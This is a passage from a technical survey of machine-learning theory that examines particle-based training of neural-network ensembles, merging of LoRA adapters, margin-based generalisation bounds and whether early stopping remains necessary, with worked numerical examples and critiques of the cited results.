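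The neurons themselves may still drift far from their twins. Suppose a constant error e widens the gap X between a neuron and its twin, while the gap also shrinks at a rate κX, where κ measures how strongly moving the neuron in the direction of the gap affects the output. The gap settles at e/κ, and its effect on the output is √κ times that. If κ = 10⁻⁶ and e = 10⁻⁵, the neuron ends up 10 units from its twin, but the output changes by only 0.01. For this reason, Glasgow and Bruna bound the difference in predictions and doubt that a bound on the parameters is possible in general.

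The finite-width bound and the vanishing-fluctuation result both require a network that eventually fits its target exactly. Neither result directly covers SPGD, because its outputs lie between −1 and +1 and so its exponential and logistic losses can't approach zero.

*Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities* (Guillin, Nectoux and Stos, 2026) analyses an algorithm closer to SPGD, which uses one new example per step and adds no noise. The paper bounds the particle error at all times, with high probability, for squared loss and sufficiently strong weight decay. If the labels and outputs lie between −1 and +1, and the outputs have the same slopes and curvature in θ as tanh(θ), the bound requires a decay coefficient above about 2.54. Decay this strong keeps every parameter vector within 0.79 of zero in the long run.

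Decay this strong defeats the purpose of an ensemble. Any two particles receive the same example and the same prediction error, so their updates differ only in the gradient and decay terms. Under the condition, the decay outweighs the difference in gradients, so the particles steadily move closer together. Training ends with M copies of one model, and the infinite ensemble also shrinks to a point mass.

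### Error bounds with added noise

Added noise keeps the particles spread out. For mean-field Langevin dynamics in continuous time, the 2025 paper by Nitanda and colleagues gives the bound

(objective per particle with M particles) − (minimum for the infinite ensemble) ≤ B/M + exp(−2αλt)Δ₀,

where the objective includes weight decay and the entropy penalty, Δ₀ is the initial gap, λ is the noise level and α is the log-Sobolev constant from the previous section. The first term is the price of using finitely many particles, and it doesn't grow with time. The second is unfinished optimisation.

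If the base models' outputs lie between −R and R and the second derivative of the loss is at most β, they give B = βR²/2. They assume that replacing one particle changes the ensemble's output by at most R/M, but the change can be as large as 2R/M, which would make B four times as big. The smaller value is still correct for the error that remains after unlimited training, because M independent draws from the best measure achieve it.

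For the logistic loss, β = 1/4. With R = 1, B is 0.125, so 100 particles leave a gap of at most 0.00125. One of the paper's experiments used R = 10, which makes B = 12.5 and the gap at most 0.25 for 50 particles or 0.025 for 500. An ensemble that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.69, so the bound on the gap is small only with 500 particles. With that experiment's noise and weight decay, the formula for α gives a value below exp(−50,000), so the optimisation term gives no useful guarantee for a run of 200 epochs. Finite steps add another error, which is divided by αλ, so the full bound is also useless for this experiment.

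A small gap in the objective also limits the error in the predictions. The squared error of an average splits into M terms for single particles and a term for each pair. The single-particle terms add up to at most 4R²/M. Each pair's term is small if the pair is nearly independent. After unlimited training with very small steps, the mean squared difference from the infinite ensemble at any input is at most

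4R²/M + 8R²√(B/(λM)).

With R = 1, B = 0.125, λ = 0.1 and 10,000 particles, the first part of the bound is 0.0004 and the second, which comes from possible correlations, is 0.089. The second part makes up nearly all of the bound, and halving it takes four times as many particles.

Arnese and Lacker show that this correlation estimate can be far too high. They measure dependence by the relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the distribution of k particles and that of k independent draws. Earlier work bounded this entropy by a multiple of k/M, and they improve the bound to order k²/M². A Gaussian example shows that no faster rate holds in general. For a pair among 1,000 particles, the two rates are 0.002 and 0.000004 before constants. The covariance between two outputs is at most of order the square root of the entropy, so the faster rate would make the correlation part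 of the prediction error shrink like 1/M instead of 1/√M.

Over a fixed training time, their theorem requires noise and a velocity with six bounded derivatives. Tanh models with bounded inputs satisfy the derivative condition. The constants grow exponentially with that time. To get a bound that holds for all times, they also assume weak interaction and displacement convexity, which is convexity along the paths that transport takes. Displacement convexity is equivalent to the objective being convex in the particles' positions, and the objective for training a vote of neural networks isn't generally convex in this sense. They leave open the case where the objective is convex only along mixtures, as it is for infinite ensembles.

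### Merging separately trained networks

Nitanda and colleagues use propagation of chaos to justify a way of combining networks. They train J networks of M neurons each, independently and with the same settings, then put all the neurons into one network of JM neurons with equal weights. For networks with one hidden layer, the merged network's output is exactly the average of the J outputs.

The long-run bound on its squared prediction error is

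4R²/(JM) + (8R²/J)√(B/(λM)) + 2R²B/(λM).

Merging divides the first two terms by J, because the networks' random errors are independent. The last term reflects a bias that all networks of size M share, so merging doesn't reduce it. With the same numbers as before, merging eight networks lowers the bound from 0.090 to 0.011. A single network of 80,000 neurons has a bound of 0.032. The difference comes from the pessimistic estimate of correlations within a network, so it doesn't show that eight small networks are better than one large one. If pairs became independent at Arnese and Lacker's rate, the two bounds would be of the same order.

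On synthetic data, they trained 20 networks at each of several widths, from 50 to 500 neurons, and merged up to 20 at a time. One task was to separate two noisy circles, and the other was a regression with 100 inputs. The largest difference between the merged network's outputs and those of a network with 10,000 neurons shrank as either J or M grew. This measures closeness to a very wide network, not accuracy.

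They also applied the method to fine-tuning language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix fixed and learns a small correction to it, called an adapter, as a product of two thin matrices. A correction of rank 32 is a sum of 32 terms, each mapping one input direction to one output direction. Apart from a scaling factor, it is an average of 32 linear neurons. To merge eight adapters, one averages their correction matrices. The result is a single matrix of the usual size, so the merged model takes no more memory or time to run than the original.

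The main experiment used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on eight datasets of commonsense questions. After three epochs of training with slight noise, the merged adapter averaged 82.74% accuracy on Llama 2, against 78.69% for the best of the eight adapters. On Llama 3 the figures were 87.30% and 85.26%. The merged adapter did better on every dataset except one, where it scored 0.11 percentage points lower on Llama 3. The best adapter was chosen by its average score on these same datasets, which favours it, so the gain over a typical adapter is probably larger.

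However, the merged model used eight training runs, and the paper compares it only with the individual adapters from those runs, not with a single adapter trained for eight times as long or one of rank 256. The experiment therefore shows that combining eight finished adapters is better than keeping only the best one, but not that eight runs are the best use of the computing time.

The experiment is also outside the theory, as Nitanda and colleagues acknowledge. The linear neurons have unbounded outputs, and the optimiser is a noisy version of AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. The adapters also sit inside a deep network, so averaging the correction matrices is not the same as averaging the eight models' predictions.

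A second experiment, with only one epoch of training, shows how badly merging can fail. The table gives average accuracy over the eight datasets, in per cent.

| Model | Noise level λ | Best adapter | Mean of the eight adapters | Merged adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 80.74 | 69.15 | 43.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10⁻⁵ | 80.03 | 70.32 | 75.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10⁻⁴ | 77.42 | 71.71 | 81.63 |
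| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 85.76 | 85.57 | 86.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10⁻⁵ | 85.83 | 85.24 | 86.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10⁻⁴ | 84.89 | 84.57 | 86.55 |

On Llama 2 without noise, the merged model was far worse than the average adapter. Nitanda and colleagues report that training seldom converged in one epoch at the two lower noise levels, and they attribute the improvement at the highest level to faster optimisation. On Llama 3, where one epoch was enough, merging helped about as much at λ = 0 as at λ = 10⁻⁵. Whether the adapters had converged seems to have mattered more than the noise.

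## The argument that early stopping becomes unnecessary

The guarantees for flows and particles concern the training loss. Early stopping deals with a different problem, a low training loss combined with a high error on new data. Nitanda and Suzuki write that SPGD leaves its users "free from both handling the penalization term and adjusting early stopping timing". They also object to early stopping because it can end training before the method has found a classifier complex enough for a hard task. Their argument has four steps:

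1. Boosting needs early stopping to limit the L1 norm of its voting weights.
2. A probability measure has a total mass of one throughout training.
3. Averaging base models under a measure doesn't increase their complexity, in the sense that matters for the margin bound. The bound therefore holds for every infinite ensemble, whenever training ends.
4. Further training raises the margins, which lowers one term of the bound and leaves the other unchanged.

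The second step holds exactly, because SPGD only moves mass and never adds or removes any.

### Averaging does not add complexity

The third step uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Replace the N training labels with coin flips σᵢ = ±1 and find the base model that agrees with them best. The complexity of the set H of base models is the best agreement, averaged over all possible flips:

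Rad(H) = E_σ[ sup_θ (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢh_θ(xᵢ) ],

where sup_θ means the largest value over all parameters. A set with only one model has complexity 0, because a fixed function agrees with coin flips no better than chance. If the base models can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the inputs, the complexity is 1.

For example, take two training inputs, x₁ < x₂, and stumps that output −1 up to a threshold and +1 beyond it. The stumps can match the flips (+, +), (−, −) and (−, +) exactly, so their best agreement is 1 in each case. Their best agreement with (+, −) is 0, so the complexity is the average (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4.

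Nitanda and Suzuki prove that the set of all infinite ensembles has the same complexity as H. For any fixed flips,

(1/N) Σᵢ σᵢh_μ(xᵢ) = E_μ[ (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢh_θ(xᵢ) ].

The right-hand side is an average of the base models' agreements, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A point mass on the best model reaches that value. For every set of flips, the highest agreement among mixtures therefore equals the highest among single models, so the averages over flips are equal too. In the stump example, no mixture of stumps can have a higher output at x₁ than at x₂, so mixtures can't fit (+, −) any better than single stumps can. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) uses the same fact for finite votes.

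Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, showed how to get from this complexity to an error rate:

1. Score each example with a ramp that equals 1 for margins up to zero and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of ρ. The average score on new data is at least the error rate. On the training data, it is at most the share of examples with margins of ρ or less.
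2. With high probability, and for all functions in a set at once, the average score on new data exceeds the training average by at most 4/ρ times the set's complexity, plus a small term for luck in the sample. The factor 1/ρ is the steepness of the ramp.
3. For votes, replace the complexity of the whole set of votes with that of the base models.

Nitanda and Suzuki extend these results to infinite ensembles. They assume that the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the set of base models is at most Cε^(−V) for some constants C and V. If a model has d parameters in a bounded region, and its output changes at most in proportion to them, a grid of about (1/ε)^d parameter settings is enough, which gives V = d. Their Theorem 1 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measure μ satisfies

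error rate ≤ inf_ρ { share of training margins ≤ ρ + (K/ρ)√(V/N) } + √(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where ρ ranges from 0 to 1 and K depends only on C. The number of training steps doesn't appear. Because the theorem covers every μ at once, it applies equally to the measure after a hundred steps and after a million.

### What a fixed total mass prevents

Schapire and colleagues describe a case in which averaging simple rules produces severe overfitting. Two of the rules are constant, and each of the others gives one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else. For any N training examples with any labels, they add up one single-point rule per example and N constant rules. The resulting vote is right on every training example, but the votes cancel exactly on all other inputs.

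However, the margin on each training example is only 1/N. With 10,000 examples and a total mass of one, this vote has an exponential loss of 0.9999, hardly better than the loss of 1 for an ensemble that always outputs zero. Boosting can scale up the weights until the loss is close to zero, but a probability measure's total mass is fixed, so this kind of memorisation barely reduces its loss.

The margin theorem also covers AdaBoost's normalised weights, even without early stopping, so it does not distinguish SPGD from boosting. SPGD's advantage over AdaBoost is that a low enough training loss gives a guarantee about the margins.

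Nitanda and Suzuki make the connection through the smooth margin,

ψ_α(μ) = −α ln[ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−yⱼh_μ(xⱼ)/α) ],

where α is a positive constant. For α = 1, this is minus the logarithm of the exponential loss. If ψ_α(μ) is positive, then for any positive ρ below it, the share of training examples with margins of ρ or less is at most

(exp((1 − ψ_α(μ))/α) − 1) / (exp((1 − ρ)/α) − 1).

The proof assumes the worst case, in which every example in that share has a margin of exactly ρ and every other example has a margin of 1. An exponential loss of 0.5 gives ψ₁ = 0.69, so at most 25% of the training examples can have margins of 0.1 or less. If ψ_α is also 0.69 for α = 0.1, the limit is only 0.25%.

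### Choosing a scale instead of a stopping time

The constant α matters because it is the reciprocal of an output scale. Suppose we multiply the ensemble's output by a number B before computing the loss. The exponential loss becomes the average of exp(−Byⱼh_μ(xⱼ)), and minimising it is the same as maximising the smooth margin with α = 1/B. The scaled ensemble Bh_μ is a vote with an L1 norm of B. Requiring a total mass of one fixes the norm, but the choice of one is not based on the data.

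A small example shows the effect of this choice. Model A has a margin of 1 on 90% of the training examples and −1 on the other 10%. Model C has a margin of 0.2 on all of them. The mixture that minimises the exponential loss at scale B gives A a weight of ln(6)/(2B), if B is at least 0.9.

| Scale B | Weight on A | Margin on the 90% | Margin on the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.88 |
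| 3 | 0.30 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The ensemble fits the 10% only if the scale B is above about 5.4. A smaller scale is better if noise has flipped those labels, because A is then right about the true labels, but the ensemble needs a larger scale if the labels are correct. Training longer at a fixed scale doesn't help in either case, because each row is already the exact minimum.

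The same example shows that further training can make the margin bound worse. At scale 1 with all the mass on C, the loss is 0.82 and no training example has a margin below 0.2. Shifting mass to A lowers the loss to 0.60, but the ensemble then misclassifies 10% of the training set. With K = 1, V = 10 and a million examples, the main part of the bound rises from about 0.016 to 0.10. The fourth step of the argument is therefore not always true, because the exponential loss is only a rough proxy for the margin term.

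The smooth margin is closer to the smallest margin when the scale B is large. It lies between the smallest margin and the smallest margin plus ln(N)/B, where N is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, the gap can be as large as 9.2 at B = 1, which is more than the whole range of possible margins, but it is at most 0.09 at B = 100.

A scale of one also limits how confident the ensemble can be. Under the logistic loss, when a label is +1 with probability p, the best output is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2.2 for p = 0.9. A scale of one caps the output at 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

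So anyone who gives up the stopping time has to choose a scale, or accept one by default. The scale has the advantage that its meaning doesn't depend on the step size or training time. But Zhang and Yu's objection to norm limits applies here too, because each candidate value needs its own training run. A single boosting run with small steps passes through a range of norms, which can be compared by regular checks on held-out data.

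No scale chosen in advance is safe for every dataset. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied votes that minimise a convex loss when noise flips each label independently with a fixed probability. They proved that for any such probability below one half and any limit on the L1 norm, there is a dataset that some vote classifies perfectly but for which the norm-limited minimiser misclassifies almost half the examples.

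The construction uses only two base models and two kinds of example, all with the true label +1. The first model outputs 2γ on the first kind, which is slightly more common, and −γ on the second, while the second model does the reverse. Weighting the models equally classifies both kinds correctly. But if γ is small enough, every weighted vote is close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line, so raising a margin that is already positive lowers the loss about as much as correcting a mistake. The minimiser therefore puts all its weight on the first model and misclassifies the second kind.

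For example, suppose γ = 0.02, 10% of the labels are flipped, the loss is exponential, and the first kind is 10% more common than the second. An ensemble with a scale of 1 puts all its mass on the first model, while a scale of 4 is enough to classify both kinds correctly. With a smaller γ, a scale of 4 would fail too.

Removing the limit doesn't always help. On another of their datasets, which has four examples, label noise makes the unlimited minimiser misclassify two. Early stopping doesn't help either, because they can rotate the data so that boosting reaches the bad minimum in its first round. They also tested boosting on 100 datasets, each with 4,000 examples, 21 features and 10% of the labels flipped. An equal vote of the features gets every true label right. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost's training error averaged 33%, and two boosting methods with gentler losses averaged 30% and 27%.

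Long and Servedio assume a norm limit fixed before seeing the data. They suspect that adapting the limit to the data wouldn't give general protection from noise, but they leave the question open.

*Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) replies that the failure comes from the linear model class, not the loss or the algorithm. In the two-model example, the ensemble can't change its output on one kind of example without changing it on the other. An infinite ensemble of neural networks can adjust its outputs on different examples far more independently. But networks flexible enough to avoid this problem may also be able to memorise wrong labels.

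### A base model that memorises the labels

Suppose noise has flipped 20% of the training labels, and one setting θ* of a base network reproduces every label, including the flipped ones. A probability measure that puts all its mass on θ* has a margin of 1 on every training example. Its exponential loss is 0.37, the lowest that any measure can reach at a scale of one. This measure is therefore a global minimum, so even perfect optimisation does not prevent the ensemble from fitting the flipped labels.

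Spreading the mass over many networks doesn't help if the loss stays at that minimum. An average of outputs between −1 and +1 can equal the label on every training example only if practically all the mass is on networks that do so individually. (With a tanh output, the networks can get arbitrarily close to this but never reach it.)

The harm from this depends on what the memorising network predicts for new inputs. If it gives each new input the label of the nearest training example, and neighbouring inputs have the same true label, it mislabels about 20% of new inputs. A network that ignored the flipped labels would label every new input correctly, although its training loss would be higher.

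This doesn't contradict the margin theorem. If the base models can fit every possible labelling of the training inputs, their Rademacher complexity is 1, so the theorem's complexity term, 4/ρ times the Rademacher complexity, is at least 4. Error rates can't exceed 1, so the bound is then uninformative. The complexity term stays constant during training, as the argument requires, but it may be too large for the bound to be useful.

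Even much less flexible models can make the bound useless. If, for illustration, the unknown constant K is 1, with ρ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the complexity term is 0.32 for V = 10 and 3.2 for V = 1,000. Reducing the larger value to 0.32 would take a million examples. A network with 30 inputs and 30 hidden neurons has more than 900 weights, so the grid argument gives V above 900.

The choice K = 1 has some support for simple base models. Koltchinskii and Panchenko report that a constant of 1 worked well in a related bound when they ran AdaBoost with simple classifiers such as stumps. Nitanda and Suzuki's second bound uses this sharper kind of result. Its complexity term is

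ρ^(−V/(V+1)) N^(−(V+2)/(2(V+1))),

which is 0.05 instead of 0.32 for V = 10. But its constant multiplies the margin term as well and may depend on V, so setting it to 1 for a large network would be unjustified.

The complexity term is constant because it covers every model in the parameter space from the start, including models that training hasn't reached. A bound that covered only the models within reach could grow with training time. For example, let the base models be tanh(θ·x), with inputs of length at most one and parameter vectors of length at most r. With N training examples, their Rademacher complexity is at most r/√N. For a million examples and ρ = 0.2, 4/ρ times this complexity is at most 0.02 when r = 1 and 0.4 when r = 20. With the exponential loss, one SPGD step of size η can move a particle by at most eη, or about 2.7η. Stopping after fewer steps therefore keeps r smaller,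 much as it limits the norm of the weights in boosting.

The argument also fails if it relies only on the total mass being one. When SPGD starts from a point mass, it is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a single network, yet the mass is one and the margin bound applies at every step. If these facts made early stopping unnecessary, no single network with bounded outputs would ever need it. Training can still overfit through the parameters of the base models, and wide networks provide evidence that this happens.

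### SPGD's experiments

Nitanda and Suzuki tested the practical version of SPGD on nine standard datasets from the UCI repository, four with two classes and five with more. The base models were logistic regressions or three-layer neural networks with as many hidden neurons as inputs. They compared ensembles of 10 or 30 particles with a single model of the same design.

They divided each dataset into ten parts. In each of ten runs, they used one part for validation, the next for testing and the other eight for training. They trained every method with several settings, chose the setting that did best on the validation part and measured its accuracy on the test part. The table gives the mean accuracy for logistic regression and for networks with the logarithmic loss, with the standard deviation over the runs in brackets.

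| Dataset | Single logistic regression | SPGD, logistic regression | Single network | SPGD, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.966 (0.019) | 0.965 (0.018) | 0.968 (0.011) | 0.971 (0.017) |
| Diabetes | 0.755 (0.046) | 0.761 (0.044) | 0.738 (0.052) | 0.757 (0.040) |
| German | 0.769 (0.041) | 0.763 (0.038) | 0.724 (0.039) | 0.775 (0.036) |
| Ionosphere | 0.892 (0.040) | 0.886 (0.038) | 0.923 (0.034) | 0.937 (0.027) |
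| Glass | 0.566 (0.066) | 0.622 (0.069) | 0.619 (0.114) | 0.659 (0.103) |
| Segment | 0.934 (0.015) | 0.913 (0.014) | 0.961 (0.008) | 0.970 (0.009) |
| Vehicle | 0.771 (0.042) | 0.780 (0.025) | 0.794 (0.053) | 0.829 (0.037) |
| Wine | 0.968 (0.032) | 0.978 (0.038) | 0.963 (0.055) | 0.984 (0.025) |
| Covertype | 0.720 (0.007) | 0.738 (0.006) | 0.772 (0.027) | 0.806 (0.025) |

With networks and the logarithmic loss, SPGD had the higher mean on all nine datasets, by 2.5 percentage points on average. Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. If we treat the ten runs as independent, the gain on covertype is about three standard errors and the gain on glass is less than one. But if the two methods were equally good, SPGD would have the higher mean on all nine datasets only about once in 500 times.

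The results for logistic regression are mixed, with five gains and four losses. The drop on segment, from 0.934 to 0.913, is also about three standard errors. An ensemble whose particles all coincide is a single logistic regression, so the ensemble could have matched the simpler model. Either training failed to find a solution that good, or it found one that fitted the training data better and the test data worse. Nitanda and Suzuki don't report the training accuracies needed to tell which happened.

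With the exponential loss, SPGD outperformed a single network on seven of the nine datasets. The largest gain was on the segment dataset, from 0.717 to 0.953. But a single network of the same design reached 0.961 there with the logarithmic loss, so most of this gain probably comes from making up for a badly trained single network.

These results are evidence that a vote of 10 or 30 jointly trained networks tends to be more accurate than one network of the same size. They don't test the claim about early stopping, because no experiment compares a run that ends early with one that continues to convergence, and none includes boosting. Nitanda and Suzuki don't say which settings they chose on the validation data. If the number of training steps was one of them, they used a form of early stopping.

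## Evidence that stopping time can still matter

Training overfits only if it reuses examples. Bach and Chizat point out that when every step uses a fresh example, gradient descent directly lowers the expected loss on new data. In practice, training passes over the same examples many times. Researchers now have a fairly detailed account of when overfitting begins in wide networks trained this way.

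### Learning comes first and overfitting later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied networks of m neurons,

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x).

The input weights wᵢ always have length one, while the output weights aᵢ are free and all start at the same constant. Each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The label is φ(u·x) plus noise of standard deviation τ, so it depends on the input only through one unknown direction u (a single-index model). Training follows gradient flow on half the mean squared error over n examples. The analysis lets m, n and d grow while the ratio α = n/(md) stays fixed. Most of the illustrations use α = 0.3, or about three parameters per example.

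For each example, the network's error is a random function of its parameters. Montanari and Urbani replace these functions with Gaussian ones that have the same means and covariances. This gives a closed set of equations for the training and test errors, which they solve numerically and approximate for large m. The equations have three regimes.

| Training time t | Errors | Direction u | L1 norm of the output weights |
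|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Training and test error fall together | Learned | Order 1 |
| Between 1 and m | Training error falls slowly, test error stays roughly constant | Retained | Between 1 and √m |
| Order m or later | Training error goes to zero, test error rises | Lost | Order √m |

In one example with τ = 0.3, a network that always outputs zero has a test error of 0.58, and the lowest achievable error is 0.045. The trained network approaches 0.045 in the first regime. Montanari and Urbani's approximate formula gives a test error between 0.13 and 0.15 at the end of training, about three times as high. By then the network is no better than a kernel method whose features don't depend on the data, because its neurons no longer point towards u. They call this "feature unlearning".

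The overfitting comes late because it requires large output weights. By a theorem of Peter Bartlett, a network can reproduce pure noise only if the L1 norm of its output weights, (1/m) Σᵢ|aᵢ|, is at least τ√(n/d)/L, where L depends on the activation function σ. Since n/d = αm, this bound grows as √m. With L = 1, τ = 0.3 and α = 0.3, the norm must be at least 16 for a network of 10,000 neurons. In the equations, the output weights grow at a rate of only about 1/m after the first regime.

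Montanari and Urbani conclude that training until the network fits every label is usually a mistake, and that the best time to stop is the end of the first regime. They trained real networks by stochastic gradient descent on 200-dimensional inputs, and the Gaussian equations described the results well.

Their rigorous results cover less. If the activation function is bounded and the initial input weights don't depend on the data, then with high probability the test error exceeds the training error by at most

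C(a₀ + a₁t)²/√m

at every time t, where C, a₀ and a₁ don't depend on m. The gap therefore stays small as long as t is much less than m^(1/4). With a million neurons, m^(1/4) is 32, whereas the equations put overfitting at a time of order one million. The theorem shows that overfitting can't start too early. It doesn't show that overfitting must happen, and the numerical solutions were not precise enough to settle exactly how its timing depends on m.

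They also find that larger networks start to overfit later, but they hold α fixed, so the training set grows with the network. The result doesn't show that adding particles delays overfitting on a fixed training set.

### Would bounded base models prevent this?

SPGD's binary base models have outputs between −1 and +1, so its ensembles can't raise their output weights to order √m. Neither Montanari and Urbani nor Nitanda and Suzuki study whether this prevents the late overfitting, so the following is inference.

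If every aᵢ stays between −1 and +1, the L1 norm can't exceed 1. Bartlett's bound then rules out fitting the noise once n/d exceeds (L/τ)². With L = 1 and τ = 0.3, about 11 examples per input dimension are enough. Montanari and Urbani also analyse networks whose output weights stay fixed at γ√m while the input weights train on pure noise. The training error settles above zero unless γ exceeds a threshold. In a wide network, output weights of order one correspond to a γ close to zero, well below that threshold.

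The bound assumes input weights of length one, but the input weights θ in tanh(θ·x) can grow. This probably makes little difference for single neurons, because tanh(θ·x) approaches a linear classifier as θ grows, and the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers is only of order √(d/n).

When each base model is itself a network, such as tanh(Σⱼ bⱼσ(vⱼ·x)), its inner weights bⱼ can grow without limit. The slow growth that Montanari and Urbani describe could then happen within each base model, even though the total mass of the ensemble stays at one. Fixing the total mass therefore probably prevents this kind of overfitting for single neurons with plenty of data, but not for flexible base networks.

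### Stopping early resembles a penalty on movement

The stopping time also limits how far the parameters can move. Since the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the measure's speed, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the distance travelled by time T to the square root of the product of T and the drop in loss. For example, an infinite ensemble that starts with zero output can lower its exponential loss by at most 0.63, so it can move at most 0.8 by T = 1 and 8 by T = 100.

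Acciaio and colleagues prove a closer connection for short training times. Let μ₀ be the initial measure and μ_T the measure at time T. They show that μ_T nearly minimises

Φ_T(ν) = L(ν) + W₂(μ₀, ν)²/(2T),

the training loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from the start. This is the objective of the JKO scheme, with one step of size T instead of many small ones. The shorter the training, the heavier the penalty.

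Stopping early and penalising movement give nearly the same result when the stopping time T is small, but not when it is large. For example, suppose the loss is θ²/2, with a single parameter θ that starts at 1. Gradient flow reaches exp(−T) at time T, while the minimiser of the penalised loss is 1/(1 + T). These values are 0.905 and 0.909 at T = 0.1, 0.37 and 0.50 at T = 1, and 0.00005 and 0.09 at T = 10.

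The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and trainable output weights. It assumes that:

- the inputs, the activation function and its slope are bounded
- the loss is a smooth convex function of the prediction error, with a minimum of zero
- the training loss grows at most in proportion to the mean squared length of the parameter vectors

Squared error satisfies these conditions, but the exponential and logistic losses do not have the required form. The bound is

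Φ_T(μ_T) ≤ inf Φ_T + CT[1 + E_μ₀‖θ‖² + T L(μ₀)]².

The proof starts from the fact that μ_T exactly minimises the loss plus a penalty on the path taken to reach it. The penalty is the integral of (speed² + G²)/2 over the time T, where G(μ) is the root mean square of the velocity that the flow gives to μ. The speed term contributes at least W₂²/(2T). The G² term is of order T and becomes the error in the bound.

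An error of order T is large here, because the loss falls by only about TG² in a short time. Even for the untrained measure μ₀, Φ_T is within order T of its minimum. The theorem is therefore too weak to show that the flow does better than no training, although the flow clearly does better in simple cases. In the one-parameter example at T = 0.1, Φ_T exceeds its minimum by 0.0001 for the flow and by 0.045 for the starting point.

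Acciaio and colleagues checked the short-time result on a finite network with a clipped ReLU activation, trained on noisy synthetic data. Computing W₂ exactly was impractical, so they measured how far each neuron had moved from its own starting point, which can overstate W₂. They also only approximated the penalised minimiser. For short times, the trained network and the approximate minimiser had moved by similar amounts. They describe this evidence as "supportive rather than definitive". They tracked training loss and parameter size, so the results don't establish whether stopping early improved the test error.

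They also give a heuristic reason why it might. If changing one training example perturbs the flow only in proportion to the distance travelled, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most of order √(T L(μ₀))/N for N training examples. Training four times as long then doubles the bound. They don't prove the perturbation estimate that this bound depends on.

### Where training ends if nobody stops it

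Training forever can still favour some solutions over others. Acciaio and colleagues prove that if the flow converges in W₂ to a global minimiser, no other global minimiser is closer to the starting measure, when distance is defined as

d_G(μ, ν) = the smallest value of ∫ G(μₜ) × speed dt over all paths from μ to ν.

Movement costs more in this distance where the loss is steep. They interpret the theorem as implicit regularisation that survives infinite training time.

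But this distance is often the same for different minimisers. G is zero wherever the loss is at its minimum, so a path that stays within the perfect fits has zero length. Take a model with two parameters and loss (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)²/2, starting from (0, 0). Every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 fits perfectly. The flow ends at (0.5, 0.5), which is at d_G distance 0.5 from the start, but so are (1, 0) and even (1000, −999). So a solution can be nearest in this sense and still have enormous parameters. More generally, the distance to the flow's limit is the total drop in loss, from which we can infer little about the test error.

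One result for linear models uses the ordinary W₂ distance, under which (0.5, 0.5) is the nearest perfect fit. In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) train a Gaussian distribution over linear models that have more parameters than training examples. They minimise the average loss of the individual models, not the loss of their average prediction. If gradient descent converges to a global minimum, it reaches the minimising distribution closest in W₂ to the initial one. They also show that drawing linear models from the initial distribution and training each one independently gives the same final distribution.

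In the two-parameter example, each model moves straight to its nearest point on the line. The ensemble keeps its initial spread along the line, where the data give no information, and loses all its spread perpendicular to it. This limits unnecessary movement, but every member still fits every training label exactly, including any noise. The theorem compares perfect fits only with one another, not with a run that stopped before fitting the noise.

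For classification with wide networks, the corresponding result is about margins. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, study the 2-homogeneous neurons of their 2018 theorem with no penalty, using the logistic loss or another loss with an exponential tail. On separable data the flow then diverges, so the 2018 theorem doesn't apply. Instead, they follow the normalised measure, which weights each neuron in proportion to its squared length and rescales the total to one. If this measure converges, its limit has the largest minimum margin of any ensemble with total weight one.

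Like the 2018 theorem, this one requires an initial measure that covers every direction, and excludes ordinary ReLU neurons. A version for ReLU needs an assumption that they consider too strong. They leave open whether the normalised measure always converges and give no bound on how long convergence takes.

This is the same limit that boosting reaches with very small steps, but over infinitely many neurons. The resemblance is especially clear in a simpler case they analyse, where the neurons' directions stay fixed and only their lengths change. There, gradient descent approximately maximises the smooth margin at an output scale B that rises throughout training. So when the output weights are free, choosing when to stop training amounts to choosing this scale, which SPGD fixes at one.

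Whether the maximum-margin limit is a good classifier depends on the labels. Chizat and Bach prove an error bound for data whose two classes remain a distance Δ apart when projected onto some r directions. For n examples and inputs of length at most R, its main term is proportional to

(R/Δ)^((r+3)/2)/√n,

up to a small change in the exponent. With R/Δ = 10 and r = 2, the numerator is 316, however many inputs there are. If only the output weights train, the bound uses the full number of inputs d in place of r, and for d = 15 the numerator is a billion. Training both layers can therefore exploit simple structure, even when it continues forever.

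A few wrong labels are enough to make this guarantee useless, because the maximum-margin ensemble must fit them too. If R = 1 and a mislabelled example lies 0.01 from a correct one, R/Δ is at least 100 and the numerator is at least 100,000. Chizat and Bach used clean labels in their experiments. They placed nine clusters on a two-dimensional grid, gave each cluster a random class, and added irrelevant inputs. Networks of 1,000 ReLU neurons had lower test errors when both layers were trained than when only the output layer was. These results support training to convergence on clean, separable data, but they don't address noise.

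Training can also pass near a quite different classifier on the way to its final one. When Chizat and Bach started a network with very large random weights, it first approached the maximum-margin solution of a kernel method and later moved to the one their theorem predicts. Stopping then would have given the kernel solution, so the stopping time can matter even without noise.

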